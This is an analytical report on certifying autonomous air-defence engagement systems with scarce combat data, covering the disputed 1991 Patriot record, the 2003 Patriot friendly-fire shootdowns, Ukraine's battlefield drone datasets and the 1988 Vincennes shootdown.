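# Certifying autonomous engagement systems when real combat data is scarce

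## Autonomous engagement systems and the shortage of combat data

An autonomous engagement system is a weapon system that can classify a target and fire on it with little or no human action. The best-known examples are air defences. Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles, and Aegis, the radar and missile system aboard US Navy cruisers and destroyers, both have modes in which the computer selects a target and launches unless somebody stops it. Armed forces wanted these modes because some attacks leave people too little time to respond. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Army air defences, judges in *Patriot Wars* that shooting down a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a human to take a direct part.

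Before forces use an autonomous engagement system, a responsible authority must certify it by deciding that the evidence supports its use under stated operating conditions. These are the places, targets, traffic, weather, equipment states and crews that the safety claim covers. For an air defence system, they all occur together only in war, so designers and testers work mostly with simulators, test ranges and limited combat records.

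### How an engagement runs

A typical Patriot battery has one radar, six to eight launchers and a control station staffed by two to four people. *Patriot*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the station as the only crewed part of the battery.

The radar detects an object by sending out pulses and picking up an echo. The computer combines successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and height. Classification uses the track to work out what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification determines whether it is friendly, hostile or civilian, usually with IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders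 break and crews sometimes switch them off or set the wrong code.

The crew then adds information the radar cannot supply, such as reports from headquarters about who is flying where. It applies the rules of engagement, the standing orders on what it may shoot at, and decides whether to fire. An operator can still abort the missile after launch. The Patriot missile of 1991 reached about 1.5 kilometres per second within 12 seconds and had a range of some 60 kilometres, so the crew had perhaps a minute to abort at long range and a few seconds at short range.

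Each step takes the previous step's output as given, so an early mistake carries through to later steps. If the computer classifies an aircraft as a missile, everyone who acts on that classification applies the rules for missiles, as happened with a British Tornado over Iraq in 2003.

Patriot's computer does most of the work in both of the system's control modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. If a distracted or puzzled crew does nothing, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but shoots in automatic mode. Hawley criticises automatic mode for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which operators can steer the process once it is running.

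One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A nearly autonomous system made sense there because the alternative was a nuclear strike and there was little else to hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace full of friendly and civilian aircraft. Hawley calls its engagement rules "brittle", meaning that they cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode.

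### Written rules and learned software

The versions of Patriot and Aegis involved in the well-documented accidents ran on rules that engineers wrote. Such a rule might classify any object on a certain path above a certain speed as a ballistic missile. If the rule is bad, an investigator can read it, find the condition that caused the error and rewrite it.

Much newer software learns from data instead. Its developers show a program many labelled examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Because nobody writes a rule for what a tank looks like, nobody can point to the faulty line of code when the program mistakes a tractor for a tank. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force, describes how this affects testing. Testers must also examine the training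 data, because gaps and biases in it cause faults in the product. The software's behaviour is statistical, and if it goes on learning after delivery, it will differ at least slightly from the version that passed the test, so testing has to continue. The committee also found a more basic difficulty in knowing what requirements to test such a system against. It held that the ordinary principles of systems engineering still apply.

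The old cases are good evidence about how crews act under pressure, what happens when forces move a system from one setting to another, and what happens when nobody keeps records. But they are a poor guide to how learned software will fail, and they cannot show whether it would have done better or worse in the same place.

### Several different shortages

"Combat data is scarce" runs together several problems, and relieving one of them can leave the others untouched.

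The most obvious reason for the shortage of combat data is a lack of engagements. No missile defence had fired in combat until 1991, and test flights are too few to fill the gap. CSIS lists 15 for the newest Patriot interceptor between March 2009 and October 2020, most of them with two or three missiles fired. The shortage has eased a good deal for Patriot itself, though a newly built system still starts with no combat data. The same CSIS page counts up to 177 occasions on which the Saudi-led coalition engaged missiles from Yemen, Ukraine has used Patriot since 2023, and the war between the United States and Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has used up interceptors quickly. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) indicates the scale, though the number of missiles fired is not the number of engagements with a known outcome.

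An engagement adds little usable combat data if its records are unreliable. On 1 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the first statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences but said the cause was still under investigation. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* then relayed a report, based on three people's accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot them down. Anyone who had used the first statement to record the incident as a failure of ground-based air defences would probably have recorded the wrong weapon.

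Secrecy may also keep good records from a certifier, particularly one who works for an allied government. Public information is often similar in quality to Walla's *כמות מיירטים של שבוע שלם* (2026), an Israeli news report that American forces fired up to 70 Patriot missiles at a single Iranian barrage. The account comes from American and regional officials, and a press figure like this cannot replace an engagement log.

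Combat data also goes out of date as attackers change their weapons and tactics and defenders update their equipment. According to Walla's report, Iran uses warheads that split, and *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes strikes that mix attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles. CSIS says today's Patriot bears little resemblance to the one the Army deployed in the 1980s, so much of its combat record comes from substantially different versions of the system.

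The most important shortage for safety is of data on friendly and civil aircraft that could be mistaken for threats. Friendly and civil aircraft fly past air defences all the time, but on nearly every pass the transponder responds and nothing happens, so nobody has a reason to study the data. A certifier needs to know about the rare pass in which the transponder fails, the track looks wrong and the crew is expecting an attack. A whole war may produce only a handful of these passes, and another hundred successful intercepts of ballistic missiles would add almost nothing to what anyone knows about them.

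### Patriot in 1991: a success rate nobody could fix

The 1991 Gulf War is the clearest example of the problems bad records cause. Even the basic question of whether the interceptors destroyed the missiles they were fired at was disputed.

Iraq attacked Israel and Saudi Arabia with Scuds, Soviet missiles that its engineers had modified to roughly double their range. According to the Army, Patriot's engineering tests against missile targets had been completely successful. But the modified Scuds tended to break up as they descended, so that the warhead section fell ahead of a stream of debris, and the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, had to rewrite Patriot's software during the war. Patriot engaged about 44 of the modified Scuds. The Army put its success rate at 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

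*Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), written by a panel of the American Physical Society, is the fullest account of the dispute that followed. It traces the dispute to a decision not to routinely run the Army's Patriot control stations with data recorders, apparently because people feared that the recorders might cause malfunctions. To preserve a track, an operator had to press a button for a printout during an attack. Israeli forces attached recorders to a few units late in the war but collected little data.

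The remaining evidence of Patriot's performance consisted of printouts, crew reports and craters. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, examined this material for Congress and found track printouts for only about 20 per cent of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. He had reason to distrust crews' memories, since radar tapes from the Aegis cruiser Vincennes had shown in 1988 that officers misremembered whether an airliner was climbing or descending. Patriot's displays were also unreliable. Its chief engineer told auditors that the system would record a kill even if the missile's fuse went off at up to six times the required distance from the target, where it had almost no chance of destroying it.

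A single engineer investigated about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia, days or weeks afterwards, when workers had often filled in the craters. The Army still counted a lack of reported ground damage as evidence of success, which biased the score upward because the searches were so limited.

GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the same evidence in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). It found strong evidence of a kill, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of the 44 engagements (roughly four), and weaker evidence in another 16 per cent (roughly seven). The 9 per cent is the share of engagements with strong evidence of a kill, although people sometimes mistake it for Patriot's true success rate.

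The sharpest challenge came from Theodore Postol and George Lewis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worked from television footage. The footage was too coarse to measure a near miss, but it could establish a wide one. A television camera takes a frame every thirtieth of a second, in which time a Scud at typical intercept height moved about 70 metres, while a Patriot warhead had to burst within 5 to 10 metres of the Scud to be effective. Postol and Lewis used the distance the Scud moved between frames as their unit of length, and called an attempt a clear miss only if the Patriot's fireball first appeared at least three units from the Scud. The burst could have happened at any moment since the previous frame, so timing could account for at most one unit of the gap. That left at least two units, or about 140 metres in a side-on view. An oblique view makes distances look shorter,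 so the true gap could only be larger.

By this test, 24 of 32 filmed attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so Postol and Lewis judged the result by what happened next, such as a bright flash where the object hit the ground. They scored 29 engagements in all and found no warhead kills. They counted 28 as failures, and in the remaining one the Scud may have fallen outside the defended area.

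GAO (1992) recorded experts' objections that television pictures lacked depth and quality. The panel accepted these limitations but judged them irrelevant to a method used only to identify wide misses. It took more seriously the suggestion that the bright object in the pictures was a piece of fuel tank and the warhead was elsewhere. The fall times are evidence against this. From about 11 kilometres up, a warhead section takes around 10 seconds to reach the ground and a tank takes 25 to 50, and the filmed objects' fall times were consistent with warheads. O'Dean Judd, one of the six panel members, still had reservations on this point.

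The two sets of scores cannot both be right. A success rate of 59 per cent over 44 engagements means 26 successes and 18 failures. Postol and Lewis count 26 failures even after excluding possible duplicates and the one uncertain case. That is more than 18, even if every engagement that nobody filmed was a success.

That contradiction is the panel's firmest finding. The panel also judged the video method sound and thought a reanalysis was extremely unlikely to overturn the finding of very poor performance. It could not produce its own success rate because its members had not measured the tapes themselves and the Army's score for each Scud was secret. When the Physical Society offered to bring the two bodies of evidence together, the Defense Department replied in May 1994 that another review would add little. CSIS still describes the later studies as inconclusive, and Inkstick's *Behind the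 Persistent Myth of the US Army's Patriot Missiles* (2026) continued the argument into December 2026. The low estimates are better supported, but no one can responsibly give a specific success rate.

The panel concluded that the office that buys a weapon and the company that makes it should not be the only ones to evaluate it. It also concluded that, because forces cannot test such weapons under realistic wartime conditions, they should treat combat as a continuation of testing and send technical staff along to keep the data.

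All of this effort went into determining whether Patriot hit Scuds. Hildreth noted in passing that the Army's assessment did not address why the system had launched automatically at false targets. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports from the same war of close calls with friendly aircraft while Patriot was in automatic mode. Someone judging safety would be most interested in these events, but they left even less evidence than the intercepts did.

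### Where combat data is now plentiful

Drone footage is one kind of combat data that is no longer scarce. In March 2026 the Ukrainian government decided to let companies and allied states train AI models on its battlefield footage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, in *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, described this footage as millions of labelled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. DW reported that the underlying archive holds more than two million hours of drone video, with over five terabytes added every day.

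Avengers Labs, the platform for this work, holds about five million labelled frames. *Ukraine, Denmark agree on defence AI cooperation, Avengers Labs access* (Singsit, 2026) reports that Britain became the first foreign partner in August and Denmark signed a letter of intent in November. According to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026), the ministry anonymises the data, releases it after a delay and does not let British firms download it, so anyone who wants to check the labels must do so on Ukraine's terms.

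These images are a large improvement on earlier data for software that has to find a vehicle in a drone's camera picture. They come from the war itself, with real weather and camouflage, and new ones keep arriving, which helps keep the data current. They show targets including tanks, artillery, infantry, Shahed attack drones and reconnaissance drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes a separate collection of visual and thermal images of aerial targets, which is offered to firms that build interceptor drones.

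The footage helps much less with a system like Patriot. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes it as coming from daylight cameras and infrared sensors. The published descriptions don't mention radar tracks of ballistic missiles, IFF replies or airliners, which an air defence computer has to sort out. The target lists also consist of things that Ukraine wants to hit. Friendly vehicles and civilian cars must appear in two million hours of video, but there is no public information on whether anyone has labelled them carefully, including in the confusing cases.

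The only performance figure given is similarly one-sided. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that a detection system trained on the data finds 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time, across more than 100,000 video streams a month. That figure is useful to a commander, but a certifier would also ask how often the system marks something that is not an enemy target, which the ministry does not report. At that volume, even a very small error rate would produce many false detections, and the ministry says that models trained on this data already support drones that guide themselves to a target in the last stage of flight.

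A certifier in 2026 may therefore have millions of pictures of tanks and hardly any records of a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder. The evidence for a new air defence system may consist of a few dozen test flights and a simulator built by the system's own makers, with no combat data. What can anyone reasonably believe about how often such a system will fire on the wrong aircraft?

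## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three British and American airmen. In a third incident, an American fighter attacked a Patriot radar. The full American investigations are secret, but the published summaries, a British accident report and Hawley's studies explain what went wrong in some detail.

Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft. They could, however, defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. In both shootdowns, the crew thought the aircraft was a missile.

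### False missiles before the war

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what a Dallas television crew saw while living with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait in the weeks before the invasion. The battalion's screens showed ballistic missiles that did not exist and sometimes showed a friendly aircraft with a missile's symbol. In one command post, soldiers were watching what their screen showed as an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted "Don't shoot!" The soldiers later said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

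The battalion sent daily reports about the false tracks up the chain of command. Raytheon's trainer tried to get the system to reproduce them so that crews could practise, but could not. A Patriot unit in Jordan had already encountered the same problem, but nobody had told the units in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an internal paper on the lessons of the war, lists this failure to share information. It also notes that soldiers knew very little about the settings they loaded into Patriot's computer, or how those settings affected the air battle.

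The computer usually corrected these mistakes by itself, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* (2004). But in automatic mode, the system can launch a missile before the mistake is corrected. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes an air battle log from about 12 hours before the first shootdown, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and the missile launched before the crew could override it.

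### The British Tornado

The first aircraft shot down was a Royal Air Force Tornado, the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little under 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

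The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending normally towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

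The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The crew did not know their transponder was broken, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without one.

The missing reply helped the computer classify the Tornado as a missile, then seemed to confirm that classification when the crew looked for a reply and found none. The battery could also have asked for a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor, though a transponder without power would presumably not have replied in either mode.

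The crew had few other ways to check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The crew had trained on generic threats but not on how to recognise a false alarm. The board judged that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

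The British board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, puts the time at less than 10 seconds. Neither explains when the measured time begins. One figure may be the time before the supposed missile would have arrived and the other the time the crew took, but that is a guess. The difference matters because a crew can radio a neighbouring unit and ask about the target in a minute, but has time for little more than deciding whether to believe the screen in 10 seconds.

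Sources date the shootdown differently because of the time difference between Greenwich and Kuwait. The missile struck at 23:48 on 22 March Greenwich time, which was 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) gives the 22nd, while Flight International (2004) gives the 23rd.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence and disciplined nobody. The British board also found that the crew had complied with the rules. For a certifier, this is more worrying than a finding of negligence, because another crew following the same rules would probably have fired too.

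### The F-16 and the unattended radar

A day or two later, the pilot of an American F-16 got a warning that a radar was targeting him. He took it for an Iraqi air defence system and fired an anti-radiation missile, the only real one in any of these accounts. It hit a Patriot radar, but nobody was hurt. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) dates this to 24 March and CBS News to the 25th.

Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the system in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the radar mistook the F-16 for an enemy. StrategyPage adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. Riggs, who was with the battery, told CBS News that everyone thought they were under mortar attack when the American missile exploded, so the report of mortar fire may be a later misunderstanding. If the crew had left their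 seats, no one was there to stop a mistaken launch, and automatic mode has no other protection against one.

### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired, but they didn't want to give up the speed of automatic mode. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic and put the launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

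Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White of the US Navy was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. According to Central Command's summary, relayed in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same track and decided that the missile was heading for the battery itself, and each report made the other units more confident.

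The agreement among the three stations was weaker evidence than it looked. The two batteries had the same kind of radar and software, so one fault could cause the same error in both, and the command post relied on the data they sent. The display was also convincing. Riggs's Army sources said it showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the second battery's own position, and didn't resemble any false track the crews had seen.

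The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare. But he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, in which the first launcher to become ready would fire. Two missiles launched before the crew could open the page of track data that would have shown whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft.

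Under ordinary semi-automatic control, a crew can ready its launchers and still hold fire. The standby arrangement removed that option, because readying the launchers also opened fire. The order to ready them was therefore an order to shoot, although its wording did not mention shooting.

The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley's account is probably more accurate, because Riggs's sources had separately described an order to bring the launchers up that set off an automatic launch. A brief official summary could easily reduce that to an order to fire.

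Accounts also differ on what the radars had detected. Central Command's investigators concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile. Hawley (2017) instead describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. In that account, the interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found White's aircraft.

Theodore Postol, the critic of Patriot's 1991 record, suggested how an aircraft might produce such a track. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. If a second radar of the same type is tracking the same aircraft, the first may mistake an echo of the second radar's pulse for a late echo of its own. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* uses the example of a 0.1-millisecond delay, in which a radar pulse travels 30 kilometres. The radar halves that distance to account for the round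 trip, so it plots a ghost about 15 kilometres beyond the real aircraft. For some heights and some distances between the radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match a ballistic missile's.

Postol calls this a guess in his title. The Army's air defence command also thought that electronic interference might have contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. If Postol is right, the two explanations are compatible, because the jet produced the track but was not where the track showed it. Nobody is likely to settle the matter, because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working, according to Riggs. Recordings were also missing from the Gulf War twelve years earlier.

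After White's death, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units did not launch again during the invasion, and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### Eleven engagements or twelve

Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units: nine against ballistic missiles and two fratricides. That gives the often-repeated fratricide rate of 18 per cent. CBS News counted 12 engagements, "three of them with our own planes". The extra one is evidently the F-16, at which Patriot did not fire.

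The Defense Science Board also counts three fratricide incidents, but it correctly describes the third as an American aircraft firing on a Patriot battery. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) counts two fratricides and lists the F-16 incident separately. If fratricide means a mistaken attack on one's own side, three incidents in the war involved Patriot, and Patriot fired on friendly aircraft in two of them.

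None of these totals seems to include the automatic launch at a false track on the day before the Tornado shootdown. Adding it to Hawley's count would make three wrong engagements out of 12, or 25 per cent. The Defense Science Board's list of briefings includes one on "Patriot Volleys 2-15", which suggests there were at least 15 volleys, though one engagement may have involved several.

The 18 per cent figure was alarming enough to make the Army act, but it is a share of the occasions when Patriot fired. Calculating the risk to a passing friendly aircraft also requires the number of aircraft that passed safely.

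### What the Defense Science Board concluded

The Board judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. The Board counted eight of the intercepts as successes because other sensors had observed them well enough, and rated the ninth a probable success. This is much better evidence than the craters and crew reports of 1991.

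The targets were also easier in one respect, since these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up as the Scuds had. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and the Arms Control Association noted that Patriot shot down none of the cruise missiles. Still, there is no good reason to doubt the favourable verdict. But it covers only performance against missiles, so a certifier could have accepted all of it without knowing how the system would treat a friendly jet.

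One of the three shortfalls the Board identified was the encrypted IFF system, which had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. An Army briefing obtained by Government Executive had similar findings: too small a share of aircraft had been positively identified in exercises in the region, and some transponders had jammed because too many systems were querying them at once.

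The Board was also concerned about the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot, Aegis ships and airborne radar aircraft lacked the links and software to exchange tracks and match them, and a battery could be "very much alone". Planners tended to assume that the systems did both.

Finally, Patriot's operating philosophy was wrong for the war. Its rules, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, and its operators had learned to trust the computer. But Iraq fired few missiles, and many friendly aircraft were in the air. The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major actions.

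The three remedies would not have helped equally in both shootdowns. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, as the British board said. It might not have saved White, because the system would not necessarily have matched his aircraft's reply to a ghost track some kilometres away. Better links between batteries might have helped the isolated crew that fired on the Tornado, but in White's case the links spread the error and made everyone surer of it. A shared picture helps most when it includes a different kind of sensor. Only the operating philosophy was clearly at fault in both cases. It is the hardest of the three to change, because operators with more control take longer to respond, and a real missile attack may not allow that time.

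### Why Safeguard's logic did not suit Patriot

Hawley attributes part of the problem to logic that Patriot's automatic mode inherited from Safeguard, which was designed to stop nuclear missiles. Missing one might mean losing a city, while firing at something harmless would only waste an interceptor, so it made sense to let the computer fire at anything that roughly matched a missile.

The same readiness to shoot is dangerous among friendly aircraft, because some of them, for part of their flight, match a rule that identifies missiles by path, speed and a missing IFF reply. Such a rule is brittle because it leaves out what an informed person would consider, such as whether Iraq owns a missile like this or whether a friendly air base lies along the object's path. Hawley's early work on Patriot, before it entered service in 1984, supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against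 aircraft.

The Army at first agreed, but it changed its position after 1991, when automatic mode seemed to have defeated the Scuds. An automatic mode that fires only at missiles is safe for aircraft only to the extent that the system classifies them correctly, and Patriot had trouble doing so.

Patriot took its way of running an engagement from Safeguard. This inheritance better explains why operators had so few points at which to intervene than why the system misclassified a Tornado as a missile, since nobody has traced the rule behind that error back to Safeguard.

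### How the Army got there

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Hawley's laboratory how the branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read the boards' documents, interviewed people and watched crews train.

In their account, the problem began with the designers, who automated what they could and expected operators to "take care of" the rest. The designers paid little attention to what the rest was, whether people could do it, or how crews should train for it. Operational tests then showed that the computer misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix this, and operators' training and procedures did not incorporate the warnings.

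After the Gulf War, users stopped pressing for a fix and kept believing that the system would not misclassify an aircraft as a missile. Crews trained for air battles much as they trained to set up the equipment, by repeating routines. The Army's evaluations tested the same routines, so crews who passed thought they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with so little training. In Hawley's view, the result was automation bias, with operators doing what the machine recommended.

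The tests that Hawley mentions were documented. CBS News cites a 1996 Pentagon report that Patriot had shown "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s, and the military confirmed further friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot with real missiles would have shot down a formation of four F-16s. Boese reports in *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* that the command that ran the exercises confirmed the 2000 and 2002 cases. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's operational testing until 2001, told CBS News that hitting the target got more money and attention than preventing friendly fire.

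A case study like Hawley's cannot show which link mattered most, because there was no comparable group of better-trained crews using the same software. Ding (2024) puts more weight on the gap between the Army's users and its software contractors. Hawley may also have been inclined to conclude that the Army should have heeded his years of warnings. But he had set out the dangers in a 1992 working paper, eleven years before the shootdowns, so his explanation was not simply hindsight. The British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training and trust.

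An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he could have aborted the missiles after launch. Hawley objected that the board was using hindsight, and thought the reprimand unfair to someone who had done what the Army had trained him to do. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### The same errors in the improved software

In December 2004 the Army announced that lessons from the war had already improved Patriot's performance. The main software revision, Post-Deployment Build 6, went through an operational test after a training period from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The Army had accepted that two people in a van could no longer run an engagement alone, so it also tried a new command post modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser.

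Hawley's team evaluated human performance in the test. Fratricides were "still all-too-frequent", as were conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network links. Many of the human errors from 2003 also reappeared.

His report gives no counts. The crews had attended training but had not reached the required standard, so a failure might have come from the software, the crew or both. The organisers rewrote many test events to work around what the crews could not do. The test therefore cannot show whether the new software classified tracks better than the old, but the revised system still fired on friendly aircraft in simulation when operated by the kind of crew the Army supplied.

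The Army's evaluators concluded that using the new software required more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. But the request to release it mostly left out the human problems, and Hawley describes enormous pressure to approve the system first and fix it later. Part of the cause was administrative. When a test finds an equipment fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and the evaluator monitors progress. But the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training.

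Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, especially when something unexpected happened.

### What a certifier should have asked before the war

Several of the dangers could have been identified on paper. Without any combat data, a certifier could have taken the published speeds and heights for aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem, assumed a dead transponder, and checked whether Patriot would classify any of the aircraft as a missile. Assuming a dead transponder was reasonable because exercises had already shown that IFF often failed.

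A certifier should also have asked what would happen if commanders changed the controls during the war. The standby arrangement was a new way of operating the system, and a single rehearsal with simulated missiles could have shown that switching the system to "ready" would cause it to fire.

Developers and testers knew that Patriot's computer sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles. The case for using the system depended on the crew catching these errors. The developers assumed that it would, but according to Hawley, nobody ever tested that assumption.

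Such a test would give ordinary crews a mix of real missiles, false tracks and misclassified aircraft, without telling them which to expect. The testers would record how many errors the crews caught, how long they took, and how many real missiles they let through by hesitating. The ghost tracks in Kuwait would have been hard to include, since Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them. But the exercises of 1997, 2000 and 2002 had already produced examples of Patriot wrongly engaging friendly aircraft.

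The little evidence available suggests the result would have depended heavily on how much time the officers had and what they expected to see. On the night White died, another battery about 100 miles further south saw his flight leader's jet turn into a missile on its screen. Riggs's sources said its officers had orders to launch but had more time because they were further from the supposed threat, so they waited to check the flight data. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had no link to its command post and full authority to fire, but this time its officers did not believe the screen and held fire.

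## The Aegis shootdowns by USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the computer presented a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew believed it. Almost the reverse happened in 1988 aboard the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser. Its computer correctly tracked an Iranian airliner from take-off, but the crew mistook it for a fighter diving at the ship and shot it down.

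The evidence is much better than for Patriot, whose recorders were not running in 1991 or 2003. The Vincennes's computers kept a second-by-second record of its tracks and of most of the buttons operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could therefore compare what the crew remembered with the data that had been available to them.

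### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988, American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate Stark by mistake, and the Navy had since told its captains that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack over the weekend of 4 July. Iran had also just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared.

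On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at a helicopter from the cruiser Vincennes. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery chased the gunboats and opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time. During the fight, the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17 with 290 people on board. Nobody at the airfield warned the pilot about the gun battle, though the control tower had passed on such warnings before.

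Under a standing order, the ship labelled every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Its radar could not show operators an aircraft's size. The sailor responsible for identification checked the airline timetable, but the flight was running 27 minutes late.

He then queried the aircraft by IFF. Transponders reply in several modes, including Mode III, which military and civilian aircraft both use, and Mode II, which is military. The airliner replied only in Mode III throughout its flight, but at about 10:20 the sailor saw a Mode II reply with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. He announced a possible F-14 to everyone on the internal voice circuit.

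Fogarty's explanation is that the equipment could have displayed a reply from another aircraft. To question an aircraft, the operator placed a "gate" over its track, and the equipment displayed replies from inside the gate, which did not move with the track. The operator set the gate as the airliner left the runway and did not touch it for almost 90 seconds, so it was still over the airfield while the airliner flew towards the ship. The air near the sea was trapping radio signals that day and carrying them unusually far, which would have let a reply from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas reach the Vincennes. Nobody has established which aircraft sent the reply.

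Another sailor tagged the track as an F-14 on the ship's large display. The crew told the regional commander that they intended to shoot at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away, and he agreed on condition that they warn it first. He had no data link to check the identification. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

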